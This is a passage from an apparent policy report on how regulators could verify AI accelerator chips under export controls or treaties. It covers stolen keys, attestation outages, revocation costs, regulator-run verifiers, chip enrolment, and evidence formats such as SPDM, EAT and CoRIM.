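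Secret arrangements have lasted longer. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Publicity about the case led several governments to cancel or suspend contracts. Yet Iran itself resumed buying almost at once, according to the CIA's internal history as reported by *The Washington Post*. The company stayed in business for another quarter century.

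The government gains the intelligence, while the chipmaker is the first to suffer from lost sales. The US government has shown through its export controls that it will give up billions of dollars in chip sales for security reasons. Buyers may also have no better supplier. Chinese companies still wanted H200s after their own regulator had questioned the safety of NVIDIA's chips. The threat of lost sales is therefore most likely to restrain demands that customers can see, such as withdrawing certificates from a whole country. It offers much less protection against a few false certificates or a copied log file.

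### Treaties between rival states

When the US Commerce Department relies on NVIDIA to enforce an export rule, the regulator is part of the chipmaker's home government. That government has little reason to deceive its licensing office, although one agency might keep a flaw secret from another. The main opponents are smugglers and dishonest operators, who cannot order NVIDIA to sign anything. If Commerce suspects NVIDIA, it can demand records and impose penalties.

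Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the computing power each uses to train AI models, and NVIDIA's attestations are the evidence of American compliance. China would then be relying on a company that the American government can pressure. China could not subpoena NVIDIA or prosecute its staff. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in Chinese data centres.

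Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, similarly distinguish domestic regulation from international agreements. They argue that domestic regulators might rely on trusted intermediaries such as cloud companies, but that the parties to an international agreement may have nobody they would all trust with so much access to their AI programmes. They therefore want verification hardware that outsiders can audit for hidden surveillance or control functions and for deliberate flaws that would let insiders cheat, which is more than an export office would need.

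The likely pattern of errors also differs. Suppose an export office monitors 10,000 chips, each with an independent 1% chance of passing when it should fail. Even if every chip should fail, only about 100 would pass, and the office would soon notice the problem. Under a treaty, there might instead be a 1% chance that the home state has corrupted the endorser. If it has, all 10,000 chips could pass falsely at once, whenever the state chose. Collecting more reports from the same chips would not reduce this risk.

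A treaty's evidence also has to withstand accusations made in bad faith. A state that wants to leave an agreement could claim that its rival's chipmaker had forged the reports or hidden a backdoor. China suggested that the H20 had a backdoor without publishing a test, and NVIDIA could answer only with a denial and its own documents. Treaty members would need evidence that a suspicious party's experts could check without trusting the company.

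## Leaked keys, outages and discontinued services

An honest chipmaker under no government pressure can still mislead a regulator by accident if thieves copy its keys. It can also leave the regulator without verdicts if its servers go down or it closes a service it no longer wants to maintain.

Someone who obtains a key they should not have can forge attestations, so that bad chips pass verification. During an outage, good chips cannot be verified, usually for hours or days. If the manufacturer discontinues the service while its chips are still in use, they cannot be verified indefinitely. Operators notice outages quickly and usually hear in advance that a service will close, but a forgery can go unnoticed for years.

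### How far each failure spreads

The recovery times below are rough estimates.

| What fails | Kind | Chips affected | How it shows | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief copies the root key | Forgery | All chips under that root | Possibly never, unless a false chip contradicts other records | Months or years: verifiers need a new trust anchor and chips need new certificates |
| Thief copies an intermediate key | Forgery, then denial after revocation | One model, processor family or factory | As above | Weeks or months, if the maker has a reliable list of genuine chips |
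| Factory creates weak keys or leaks copies | Forgery | One batch, or everything made the same way | An outsider finds the weakness or the copies | Months if chips can create new keys; otherwise replacement |
| Attacker extracts a chip's secret | Forgery | One chip at a time, but all chips of that design are vulnerable | Two conflicting reports from one identity, or nothing | Days to revoke one chip; a hardware flaw lasts as long as the hardware |
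| Certificate status service goes down | Denial | Every chip whose verifier needs a fresh answer | Timeouts | Hours |
| Reference-value service goes down | Denial | Every chip whose verifier has no saved copy | Timeouts | Hours |
| Thief copies the verdict-signing key | Forgery | Every chip, for regulators that accept this verifier | Verdicts that are missing from the verifier's logs | Days to change the key, longer to recheck old verdicts |

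The damage from a stolen key depends on the key's place in the certificate chain. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD keeps its root key in tamper-resistant modules and uses it only to sign one intermediate key per processor family. A thief with an intermediate key could forge certificates for any number of nonexistent chips, but only in that family.

According to an IETF wiki page, one public NVIDIA service distributes reference values for GPUs, network cards and switches. An outage could therefore affect all three. Zhang, Labiod and colleagues (2024) warn in *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* that a single verifier can fail through a denial-of-service attack, a break-in, congestion or a lost internet connection. With several verifiers, others could take over in such cases, but all of them would accept attestations forged with a stolen root key.

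### Keys extracted from server processors

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that the attack on AMD's Milan processors mentioned earlier needs only software. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published in May, covers the first part and describes it as a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. AMD replied that its expert saw no need to act on the second part because it depended on the first. That reply may satisfy a customer whose cloud company keeps its firmware up to date, but it does not help a regulator facing a dishonest operator, who could use an extracted secret to sign a report showing the latest firmware. Most of the fixes that Shen and Qin propose require changes to the silicon or the permanent start-up code, so they would protect only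 future chips. A cautious regulator would reject attestations from Milan processors, or accept them only from sites that inspectors visit.

Intel's processors have a similar problem. Researchers disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025, a month after a related physical attack called WireTap. Each needs equipment costing less than $1,000, and TEE.fail worked on fully updated machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster* that they could then sign any attestation report they liked. They also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. The GPU's signature was genuine, but the work ran without the protection the attestation implied.

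Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that the technology is not designed to resist such physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption with a microcode update. TEE.fail also affects AMD processors, and AMD planned no firmware update either, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The affected processors will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

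According to the same review, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. None of the published attacks described here took a key from an NVIDIA GPU, but if an equally fast attack on accelerators existed, an operator could extract 1,000 keys in 250 hours, send the chips elsewhere and answer the regulator from an ordinary computer. If the regulator checked each licensed identity, the operator would at least have to extract a key for every diverted chip, whereas one stolen key is enough to fool a service that accepts any genuine processor.

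Makers sometimes fix attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) discloses another physical attack, which affects Milan and later server processors. AMD had released the fixes between November 2025 and April 2026. The Milan update did not change the bootloader's version number, so a verifier that compared only that number could not distinguish updated machines from vulnerable ones.

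Flaws that leave the chip's secret intact are easier to repair. Google researchers found one that could let an attacker load malicious microcode on AMD processors. AMD issued new microcode and, for some machines, new firmware that lets customers confirm through attestation that the fix is in place.

### Leaked signing keys

Chipmakers and computer makers also have to protect the keys they use to sign software. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and later published two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware as NVIDIA software.

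In 2023 extortionists published files stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. In the files, the security company Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and keys for 116 products that use Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks the first firmware a machine runs. Each machine stores a fingerprint of its Boot Guard key permanently in fuses, so MSI could not replace the keys in computers it had already sold.

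Attestation can still detect altered firmware after a firmware-signing key is stolen if the chip reports a fingerprint of its firmware. The altered firmware's fingerprint will not match the reference values, even though its signature is valid. But AMD's attestation keys depend on firmware version numbers rather than fingerprints, so altered firmware with a valid signature and the right version number could obtain the same attestation key as the genuine firmware.

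A theft from Microsoft in 2023 suggests what could happen if someone stole a key used to sign verdicts. Hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, and forged tokens to read email at 22 organisations. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department administers American chip export controls. The State Department discovered the intrusion in its own logs about a month after it began, before Microsoft had noticed. A regulator that keeps its own record of the evidence and verdicts would have a similar chance of spotting forged verdicts.

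### Weak keys in certified chips

In October 2017 researchers revealed that a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon had been producing weak keys since at least 2012. Anyone who knew a public key could compute the private key without access to the chip or the factory, at an estimated cost of no more than $40,000 for a common key length. The library was in smartcards and in the security chips of many PCs, and some of these products had passed official security certification.

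The flaw affected about 760,000 Estonian identity cards, which citizens use to sign documents, bank and vote online. The researchers warned the government on 30 August 2017. The government told the public on 5 September but kept the cards working, and people voted with them in October's local elections. On 3 November, the government suspended the affected certificates. Cardholders could update their cards online or at an office until the end of March 2018.

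Estonia could recover because its ID cards could create keys of a different type, and the state could certify the new keys for citizens it already knew. An accelerator whose only identity key comes from fuses could not switch keys this way, so its maker would have to replace the device unless it had a second secret in reserve.

Shared code can spread such a flaw across several suppliers. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a 2026 flaw in security-chip code published by the Trusted Computing Group. A local attacker with high privileges could use it to falsify attestation keys. A regulator that compared two brands of security chip built on this code might treat matching results as independent confirmation, even though both chips could have the same flaw.

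### The cost of revoking an intermediate certificate

Suppose a factory's intermediate key has certified 200,000 genuine GPUs, and a thief uses a copy of the key to certify 50 GPUs that do not exist. If the chipmaker leaves the key's certificate in force, the 50 false GPUs pass attestation and the thief can add more. Revoking the certificate stops this, but it also makes all 200,000 genuine GPUs fail.

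For a GPU with a revoked certificate chain, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. This makes sense if someone has stolen one GPU's key, but if the stolen key signed the certificates of 200,000 working GPUs, replacing them all would hardly be realistic. The chipmaker would probably issue new certificates instead. To do that, it would need a list of genuine chips' public keys, kept where the thief could not have altered it. It would also have to get the new certificates to verifiers, because each GPU would still carry its old one. AMD might recover faster from the theft of a signing key, because it already generates chip certificates on request and could sign them with a new intermediate key.

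Now suppose a licence requires any GPU that fails attestation to stop work, and the new certificates take ten days. At an invented rental price of $2 an hour, the stoppage costs

200,000 × 240 hours × $2 = $96 million.

If the factory had changed its intermediate key after every 5,000 GPUs and destroyed the old one, the same theft would have stopped only 5,000 honest GPUs, at a cost of $2.4 million.

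These consequences explain much of the reluctance to revoke, since they fall on customers who did nothing wrong and who may demand compensation or replacements. The maker may also be unsure whether the key was stolen, for example if it can tell from its logs that an intruder reached the server but not whether the intruder copied the key. Revoking the key would make the breach public, while waiting might do the maker no harm if the thief never used the key. For a weakness such as TEE.fail, Intel would have to disqualify several generations of server processors, and it has not done so. Estonia's government also waited about two months, although it had no sales to protect.

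Makers have milder options than revoking a certificate. Intel's TCB Recovery process lets verifiers check whether a machine has the latest security updates, and an unpatched machine gets a worse status but keeps its certificate. This works only if an update can fix the flaw. A maker could also suspend a certificate while it investigates, as Estonia did. NVIDIA already uses a "hold" status for the reference files of pre-release drivers.

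A thief with the intermediate key can certify new keys but does not gain the private keys inside existing chips. A regulator that recorded every chip's public key at export could therefore keep accepting the keys it had recorded before the theft and reject the rest, even after the chipmaker had revoked the whole group.

### Availability and missing verdicts

A year has 8,760 hours, so a service that works 99.9% of the time still leaves a regulator without verdicts for about 8.8 hours. An appraisal by NVIDIA's verification service also needs the reference-value and status services. If the three fail independently, the gaps add up:

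| Availability of each service | Hours lost a year, one service | Hours lost a year, three services needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 | About 260 |
| 99.9% | 8.8 | About 26 |
| 99.99% | 0.9 | About 2.6 |

NVIDIA (2025) promises paying customers 99% availability for attestation each month. It does not count maintenance, outages shorter than 15 minutes or outages caused by cyberattacks as downtime, so a regulator could be without attestation for more than 87.6 hours a year without any breach of the agreement. NVIDIA aims to resolve critical faults within 24 hours but does not guarantee it. The customer's only remedy is a longer subscription.

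The three services may also fail together. NVIDIA lists them on the status page of its NGC cloud platform, which had an incident lasting 2 hours and 40 minutes on 10 June 2025. The notice for that incident does not specify which services failed. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC incident* (2025) records another that August, which lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, almost all the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year. The August notice does not list attestation among the affected services.

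A few hours' delay is harmless for a weekly check. The chip can still sign evidence while the verifier is down, so a regulator that collects the evidence itself can have it appraised later. A rule that switched chips off if they lacked a recent appraisal would be far more dangerous, because one outage could stop every licensed data centre at once.

The regulator also needs a rule for missing verdicts. If it always excuses them, a dishonest operator can disconnect a server and blame the network. An outage at NVIDIA would affect many operators at once, so missing verdicts from just one operator are more suspicious, though they can still have an innocent cause. Phala Network, a cloud company, describes a network fault that stopped the protected machines on one of its servers from attesting. No new protected machines could start during the incident, and no automatic alarm sounded. A fixed deadline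 of perhaps three days, followed by an inspection, would allow for most honest faults.

An expired certificate can prevent verdicts on attestations even while every server is running. In *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, Kimura noted that the signing certificate for Intel's reference data was about to expire and asked when the company would renew it. An Intel employee replied that a new one had appeared that day. Without the new certificate, strict verifiers would have had to reject the reference data for every processor that depended on it.

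Software changes can have the same effect. On 5 August 2025 NVIDIA changed how customers present access keys to its verification service, and the change was incompatible with older software. NVIDIA had also announced that, from 15 August, all three attestation services would slow down requests made without a key. A regulator's verifier needs staff who follow such notices.

### Intel's closure of its older attestation service

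On 2 April 2025, Intel closed the original attestation service for SGX, a feature that runs code in a protected area of a processor. The service supported a scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), under which each processor had its own signing key but signed as a member of a group. Sharemind explains that anyone relying on an EPID proof had to ask Intel whether it was valid. After the closure, nobody else could take over checking these proofs.

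The scheme was available on selected PCs and Xeon E3 and Xeon E processors. Intel retired it because many of these products no longer received updates and newer ones used only the replacement scheme. The company gave plenty of notice. Its *End of Life Announcement* offered two alternatives and noted that Intel had already limited access to the test version of the service in September 2024. But the replacement scheme needs a hardware feature called flexible launch control, so the owner of a working processor without it could not restore attestation by changing software.

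Intel planned a smaller retirement for October 2025, when it would switch off two old versions of the interface to its certificate service. Scott_R_Intel then announced a six-month extension in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*. Customers could move to a newer version, so no processor had to lose attestation.

If NVIDIA closed its verification service, other verifiers could take over for as long as NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data remained usable. In an example Intel published, the GPU's own certificates are valid until the year 9999, but the certificates used to authenticate its reference values expire in October and December 2027. If NVIDIA stopped renewing the reference-value certificates for an old model, a verifier would have to accept expired ones or reject every GPU of that model.

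Export controls may need to cover a chip for longer than its maker wants to support it. A regulator could therefore approve a chip model only if the chipmaker commits to run its attestation services for a minimum period, perhaps ten years, and to deposit its certificates, reference values and latest revocation list with the regulator before shutting any of them down. The chipmaker should also update the deposit while the services are running, in case the company fails without warning.

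## Verification by the regulator with the chipmaker's public certificates

A regulator that holds a chipmaker's certificates, reference values and revocation data can appraise evidence on its own computers, so it needs the chipmaker only to vouch for the chips.

### The procedure

The regulator starts by pinning the chipmaker's root key, storing it as a trust anchor and refusing any substitute that arrives with the evidence. NVIDIA publishes its certificates on a public website. For the root certificate of its rack switch trays, NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* also gives a fingerprint, which begins 69:65:30. Someone who broke into the website could replace both the certificate and the fingerprint, so the regulator should confirm the fingerprint another way, for example with a company officer in person. The regulator also has to guard its own store of trust anchors, because anyone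 who could add a root key to it could get any number of fake chips accepted.

Next, the regulator collects reference values. An IETF wiki page shows that this takes two web requests. One lists NVIDIA's files by product and firmware version, and the other returns a signed file with its fingerprint and the date of its last update. The regulator could copy the whole catalogue every day and keep the old versions. It would then notice if NVIDIA changed the file for firmware released a year earlier, and could ask why. NVIDIA signs the files for its network cards under a dedicated root, so the regulator has to pin that root too.

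The regulator can use OpenSSL, a free cryptography program, to query NVIDIA's certificate status service and check whether a certificate has been revoked. A downloadable revocation list would be better, because the regulator could check a chip without revealing to NVIDIA which chip it was checking. The certificate used to sign reference values for one NVIDIA network card includes the address of such a list.

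The regulator then sends the operator a new random number for each check. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* documents a command that passes the number to the GPUs and returns their signed reports and certificates as a file, which the operator sends back. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even a freshly signed report may contain older measurements, for instance ones the device took at startup and saved. A regulator that needs fresh measurements could occasionally require a restart just before a check.

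The regulator's software checks the certificate chain, revocation status, signature and measurements, then applies the regulator's own policy. NVIDIA's tool accepts policies written in Rego, a policy language. NVIDIA's sample policy passes a group of GPUs only if all of them have secure boot on and debugging disabled. A regulator would add a minimum firmware version and require the chip to be on the licence. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a company that lets only its own laptops onto its network, rather than every healthy laptop of the same brand. The sample policy tests only the GPUs that reported, so the regulator has to compare the reports with its list of licensed chips to find any that are missing.

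Finally, the regulator archives the evidence, the random number, the reference values, the revocation answers and the policy it applied. NVIDIA's tool can appraise a saved file again, but only with the original random number. An outsider who rechecks the file can confirm the chip's signature but not its date, because the outsider did not choose the number. The regulator can fix this by computing each number as

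*n* = H(*b*, *r*),

where H is a one-way function, *b* is a random value that a public service published that day, and *r* is the regulator's own random value. If the regulator also publishes a fingerprint of the whole archive every evening, anyone can later confirm that the chip signed after *b* appeared and before the archive's fingerprint did. The archive itself should stay confidential, since a record of which data centres run outdated firmware would help attackers choose targets.

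### NVIDIA's local verifier

NVIDIA released the first full version of its attestation software development kit (SDK) in January 2026 and had reached version 1.2.0 by March. The code is open source, so a regulator can read it, change it and build its own copy. The command-line tool appraises evidence locally unless the user chooses NVIDIA's hosted service.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the local verifier compares values on the user's machine but still contacts NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* says users can replace the reference-value service with a folder on their own disk. For certificate status, the guide shows only an online query, although users can change the address that the software contacts.

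A regulator could therefore direct the queries to its own cache of NVIDIA's signed answers. The regulator could not forge answers or extend their validity, because it would not have NVIDIA's key. If GPU answers last 24 hours, as in NVIDIA's published example, the verifier can work without a connection for at most a day. After that, the regulator has to fetch new answers or accept expired ones.

NVIDIA sells a ready-made cache called Trust Outpost, but only to customers who have an agreement with the company. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. Attestation should also fail when the cached data has expired. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which permits a local cache for one type of deployment, requires a test to show this.

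NVIDIA issues the access keys for its reference-value and status services, so it can control who downloads the data. A regulator should get its right to this data in writing, perhaps as a condition of approving the chip.

The IETF's *Lightweight OCSP Profile* (2026), an internet standard, could reduce the dependence on live queries. It describes how a certificate authority can produce status answers in advance and let others distribute and cache them, even for hundreds of millions of certificates. If NVIDIA published a daily batch of answers for all its GPUs, a regulator could download the whole batch without revealing which chips it was checking.

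### Intel's DCAP

Intel's Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP) are programs that let data centres verify Intel processors without contacting Intel for each check. A caching server stores what the verifier needs, including chip certificates, revocation lists and information about security updates. Intel generates and signs this data, so a verifier that gets it from the cache is still trusting Intel.

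Intel's *Cache Fill Modes* describes three ways to run the server. In lazy mode, it contacts Intel whenever it lacks a valid copy of the data it needs. In request mode, it contacts Intel when a machine is first set up and afterwards uses only stored data. In offline mode, it never connects to the internet. Instead, staff export the machines' registration details to a file, carry the file to a connected computer, download the matching data from Intel and carry that back.

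This is closer to fully offline use than anything NVIDIA's configuration guide describes, and it needs no special agreement. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* notes that most of the interfaces for fetching the data are open to anyone, though chip certificates require a subscription. The data still expires, usually after about a month, but Intel's administration tool includes a function for refreshing it in time. A regulator could have staff carry in new data every two weeks. Between updates, the regulator could check processors without Intel seeing which ones, but it would not learn of new revocations.

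### Veraison and other open-source verifiers

Veraison is a set of open-source components for building a verification service. The project began inside Arm, the British chip designer (Arm, *Veraison*), and now belongs to the Confidential Computing Consortium (2024), an industry group.

A Veraison service has two interfaces, one where endorsers submit trust anchors and reference values, and one where attesters or relying parties submit evidence. A core program identifies the type of evidence, looks up the matching trust anchor, checks the signature, compares the measurements with the reference values and returns a verdict. It uses a separate module for each type of evidence, so one service can appraise devices from several makers.

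In September 2025 Veraison supported several formats from Arm and the widely used format for PC security chips, but not NVIDIA's GPU reports. A regulator would have to write a module for those reports or pay someone to do so. The project warns that its simplest installation, which runs in Docker containers, is only for development and cannot handle heavy traffic. Still, organisations other than chipmakers can run such a service. Arm's *Use the verification service* points to an experimental public verifier that Linaro, an engineering organisation, built from Veraison components for simulated Arm machines.

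Open-source verification software can still rely on the chipmaker to check the evidence. Trustee is an open-source verifier that companies use to decide whether a protected machine should receive secrets such as encryption keys. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's hosted service by default. *Chapter 1. Discover*, from the software company Red Hat, describes the same arrangement for the company's own version of Trustee. A regulator that installed either version without changing this setting would run its own server but still accept NVIDIA's judgement of the GPUs.

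### Enrolling individual chips

A verifier that has the chipmaker's root key as its only trust anchor accepts any chip that the chipmaker certifies, including one that does not exist. A regulator can avoid this by enrolling chips one at a time and accepting reports only from those chips.

To enrol the GPUs in a server, an inspector would unplug the server from the network, start it from the regulator's own drive and send each GPU a random number to sign. If the server were still connected, the operator could forward the number to a GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's signature. The inspector would check each signature, record each GPU's public key, serial number and location, and run a speed test to confirm that the hardware matches the model named in the certificate.

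For an NVIDIA GPU, the regulator should record the device identity key rather than the attestation key, because the identity key survives firmware updates. AMD's server processors have no certified key that survives updates, so the regulator would need to enrol them again after each one or rely on AMD's new certificate to link the new key to the same chip.

Enrolment requires no change to the chip, because the regulator keeps its list on its own computers. The regulator can therefore enrol even those security chips on which NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from anyone else.

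Birkholz and colleagues note that it is often important to trust only specific devices, because someone who physically holds a device can attack it, so a company may trust machines on its own premises but not identical machines elsewhere. Limiting trust to enrolled chips only partly protects a regulator from such attacks, because the chips remain in the operator's building, where the operator could try to extract their keys.

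They also note that an endorser scales better than a list when there are many devices. A million keys at about 100 bytes each take up only about 100 megabytes, so the labour of enrolling devices is a bigger problem than storage. A million GPUs in servers of eight would fill 125,000 servers. At half an hour per server, enrolment would take 62,500 hours, or about 39 people working for a year. If operators replaced 5% of the GPUs each year, inspectors would also have to enrol 50,000 new ones each year.

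A cheaper method is for the regulator to get a list of exported keys from the chipmaker and inspect a random sample of the chips. The regulator then relies on the chipmaker when each key is added to the list, but not at every later check. The chipmaker could still list invented chips, but it would have to commit to them in advance and give each one a location where an inspector might look for it.

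### The load for a million chips

If a million chips each report once a day, the verifier receives

1,000,000 / 86,400 seconds ≈ 11.6 reports a second.

Suppose each appraisal takes 50 milliseconds of processor time, which is generous for about ten signature checks and some database work. At an average of 11.6 reports a second, the load is 11.6 × 0.05 = 0.58, which a single processor core could handle. If every operator answered within the same ten minutes, the verifier would receive about 1,667 reports a second and need about 83 cores, which one or two large servers could provide. Spreading the requests over the day avoids this peak and makes them harder to predict.

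The reports also take up little storage space. A GPU report with 64 fingerprints of 48 bytes each contains about 3 kilobytes of measurements. If certificates and other data bring each file to 10 kilobytes, the archive grows by 10 gigabytes a day, or 3.65 terabytes a year, which fits on one hard drive. The regulator should keep at least two copies in different places.

The regulator would also need to check each chip's certificate status once a day. If it sent a separate query for each chip, NVIDIA would have to answer another million queries a day from this regulator alone.

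False alarms would probably cost more than computers. The following estimate uses invented but plausible figures:

| Item | Assumption | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| Failed checks | 0.1% of honest chips fail each day | 365,000 |
| Cases that need a person | An automatic second attempt clears 95% | 18,250 |
| Investigators | One hour per case, 1,600 working hours a year | About 11 people |
| Engineers and a manager | Maintenance, security and a round-the-clock rota | 9 people |
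| Staff cost | $200,000 per person, including overheads | $4 million |
| Computers, storage and outside security tests | Two sites | $0.5 million |

The $4.5 million a year comes to $4.50 per chip, which is very little for hardware that can cost tens of thousands of dollars. However, if 1% of honest chips failed each day, the regulator would need about 114 investigators. Checking chips weekly would cut the number of cases to a seventh, but a diverted chip could go unnoticed for up to six days longer.

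### How the chipmaker's powers change

The table assumes that the regulator runs its own verifier and enrols chips after inspecting them.

| Power of the chipmaker | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a false verdict | Removed | The regulator reaches its own verdict |
| Loosen the appraisal policy, for everyone or for a favoured customer | Removed | The regulator writes and applies the policy |
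| Refuse to appraise evidence | Removed | The regulator's machines do the work |
| Learn which chips the regulator checks | Limited | The chipmaker no longer receives the evidence, but individual status queries still identify chips |
| Certify a chip that does not exist | Removed | An inspector cannot enrol it |
| Label a restricted chip as a permitted model | Limited | A speed test can expose the label, unless the chip runs slowly during the test |
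| Revoke a genuine certificate or refuse to issue one | Limited | The regulator can keep accepting an enrolled key, but some processors need new certificates after updates |
| Leave a stolen key's certificate in force | Limited | The regulator rejects new identities that a thief certifies, but not reports signed with a key copied from an enrolled chip |
| Withdraw reference values | Limited | Saved copies cover old firmware but not new releases |
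| Publish reference values for harmful firmware | Left | The regulator can match fingerprints without knowing what the firmware does |
| Sign reports with a retained copy of a real chip's key | Left | The signature is identical to the chip's own |
| Build a hidden function into the chip | Left | The chip reports only what its designers chose to measure |

When the regulator verifies attestations itself with the chipmaker's public certificates, the chipmaker loses mostly the powers that are easy to abuse. If the chipmaker does the verification, an employee with the right access can produce a false verdict by changing a setting on a server. The chipmaker can still cheat in ways that require preparation, such as keeping copies of keys at the factory or writing firmware that misreports. For an export office whose main opponents are smugglers, this is a large improvement for modest effort. It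 does much less for a treaty member that fears a rival government, since that government could order the preparation years in advance.

### Whether regulators have the skill

Critics could object that few regulators employ people who understand chip firmware. A regulator would have to ask NVIDIA what a measurement means, which versions are safe and how to respond to a new flaw, so it might seem to gain little by running the verification software itself.

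The objection is strongest for reference values. NVIDIA's files contain the firmware fingerprints a verifier should expect, but no description of what the firmware does. A regulator without the source code cannot judge the firmware, however skilled its staff are.

Checking signatures and comparing fingerprints is much easier, and people outside the chipmakers already do it. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, by the security company Census Labs, describes tests of attestation on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100s. The company used open-source tools alongside the makers' own services and found that the basic procedures worked as expected. Gu and colleagues worked out much of the H100's undocumented design without NVIDIA's help. A regulator could hire people with these skills or give the work to a national laboratory.

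A regulator can also hold a chipmaker to its advice more easily than to its verdicts. A false verdict can concern a single chip on a single day, whereas a statement from NVIDIA that a firmware version is safe covers every chip that runs it. The regulator can keep that statement in writing, show it to other experts and compare it with what NVIDIA tells other governments.

An unskilled regulator could still do worse than NVIDIA's hosted service, for example by forgetting to update its revocation data or leaving a known bug in its software. Even Intel says it is still improving how its service handles errors when using NVIDIA's local verifier. Before relying on its verifier, a regulator should test it with evidence that ought to fail, such as reports with an old random number, an altered signature, a revoked certificate or debugging switched on, and repeat the tests after every update.

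A regulator that runs NVIDIA's code is also exposed to its bugs. If the code skipped a check, the regulator and the hosted service might both pass the same bad chip. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its older, Python-based verifier, the GPU's report follows a published industry standard called SPDM, so the regulator could have a second team write an independent verifier. If the two programs disagreed on a report, at least one of them would have a fault.

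## Common formats for evidence from many chip vendors

A regulator can have a second team write an independent verifier only if that team can read what the chip signs. If a chipmaker kept its report format secret, the regulator would have to ask the chipmaker what each report meant, even if it had all the certificates.

Common formats also save work. Suppose four countries each run a verifier for chips from five makers. If every maker has its own format, the countries need 5 × 4 = 20 pieces of translation software. With a shared format, each maker and each country writes one piece of software, for a total of nine.

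The charter of the IETF working group that wrote the RATS architecture, reproduced in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, notes that there is no interoperable way to create and process evidence from different manufacturers. The group is trying to develop one. Standards now exist or are in draft for each stage of a verifier's work, but they leave many decisions to vendors.

### SPDM: getting measurements from a chip

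The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry standards body DMTF, is a set of messages for asking a device to identify itself and report what it is running. In March, DMTF (2026) announced that ISO and IEC had published version 1.3.1 as an international standard. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* has since reached version 1.4, but devices can lag far behind. In December, NVIDIA (2025) still listed version 1.1 for its network devices.

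To get measurements, software on the server sends the device a random number and asks for one measurement or all of them. The device returns numbered blocks, each with a type, such as "mutable firmware" or "hardware configuration", and a value, often a fingerprint. The device's signature covers the whole transcript of measurement requests and answers, so a remote regulator needs the full transcript to check it. If the server sends an unrelated message partway through, the transcript restarts, and the final signature no longer covers the earlier answers. A verifier should ignore any measurement outside the signed transcript.

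The device also declares whether it can take fresh measurements on request. If it can't, it has to restart before it can provide them.

Block numbers run from 1 to 254, and SPDM defines the meaning of only two. Block 253 is a manifest that describes the other blocks, and block 254 reports the device's operating and debugging modes. Makers can use blocks 1 to 239 as they like, so block 7 might describe firmware on one chip and a hardware setting on another. The manifest could explain the difference, but makers also choose its format. DMTF does not prescribe a format for firmware version numbers either. A verifier can use the same code to check the signature on any maker's SPDM report, but it needs that maker's documentation to interpret the measurements.

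### EAT: giving claims common names

An Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a signed list of named claims about a device, and it can contain either evidence or a verdict. The IETF published the format in April 2025 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., 2025) defines names such as `ueid` for a permanent identifier unique across all makers' devices, `hwmodel` for the model and `dbgstat` for the state of debugging functions. A regulator could index chips from several makers by `ueid` in one database.

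All claims are optional, and makers can add private ones. A token without `dbgstat` is still valid, but the regulator learns nothing from it about debugging. To prevent such gaps, a regulator could write a profile, a document specifying the claims and cryptographic methods a token must use for a particular purpose.

A profile that required only `hwmodel` would not be enough for export control. Lundblade and colleagues let each maker decide how finely the claim distinguishes its products, so a restricted accelerator and a slower export version could have the same model identifier.

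### CoRIM: supplying reference values and endorsements

A Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a file that a manufacturer or another party uses to give verifiers reference values and endorsements. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft dated 1 November, sets out the format. The draft is in the working group's last call, a final round of comments before the group submits it for approval.

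The creator of a CoRIM file must sign it, and others may add signatures. A laboratory that had examined NVIDIA's firmware could therefore countersign the company's reference values, and a regulator could require both signatures. Reference values can also describe states that a device should not be in, so the laboratory could publish fingerprints of firmware it had found harmful. In the draft's model, the verifier records who made each claim, so an auditor could tell the chip's own claims from those that the maker or laboratory supported.

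Makers can adapt CoRIM to their products through profiles. A verifier that does not recognise a file's profile has to reject the whole file. This is safer than guessing, but a verifier that supports CoRIM may therefore still be unable to use a new maker's files.

Two related drafts appear in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. One describes how to convert SPDM measurement blocks and some DICE data into the form that CoRIM verifiers use internally. The other, CoSERV, defines a common way to request reference values and endorsements from different providers.

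### Proposed formats for verdicts

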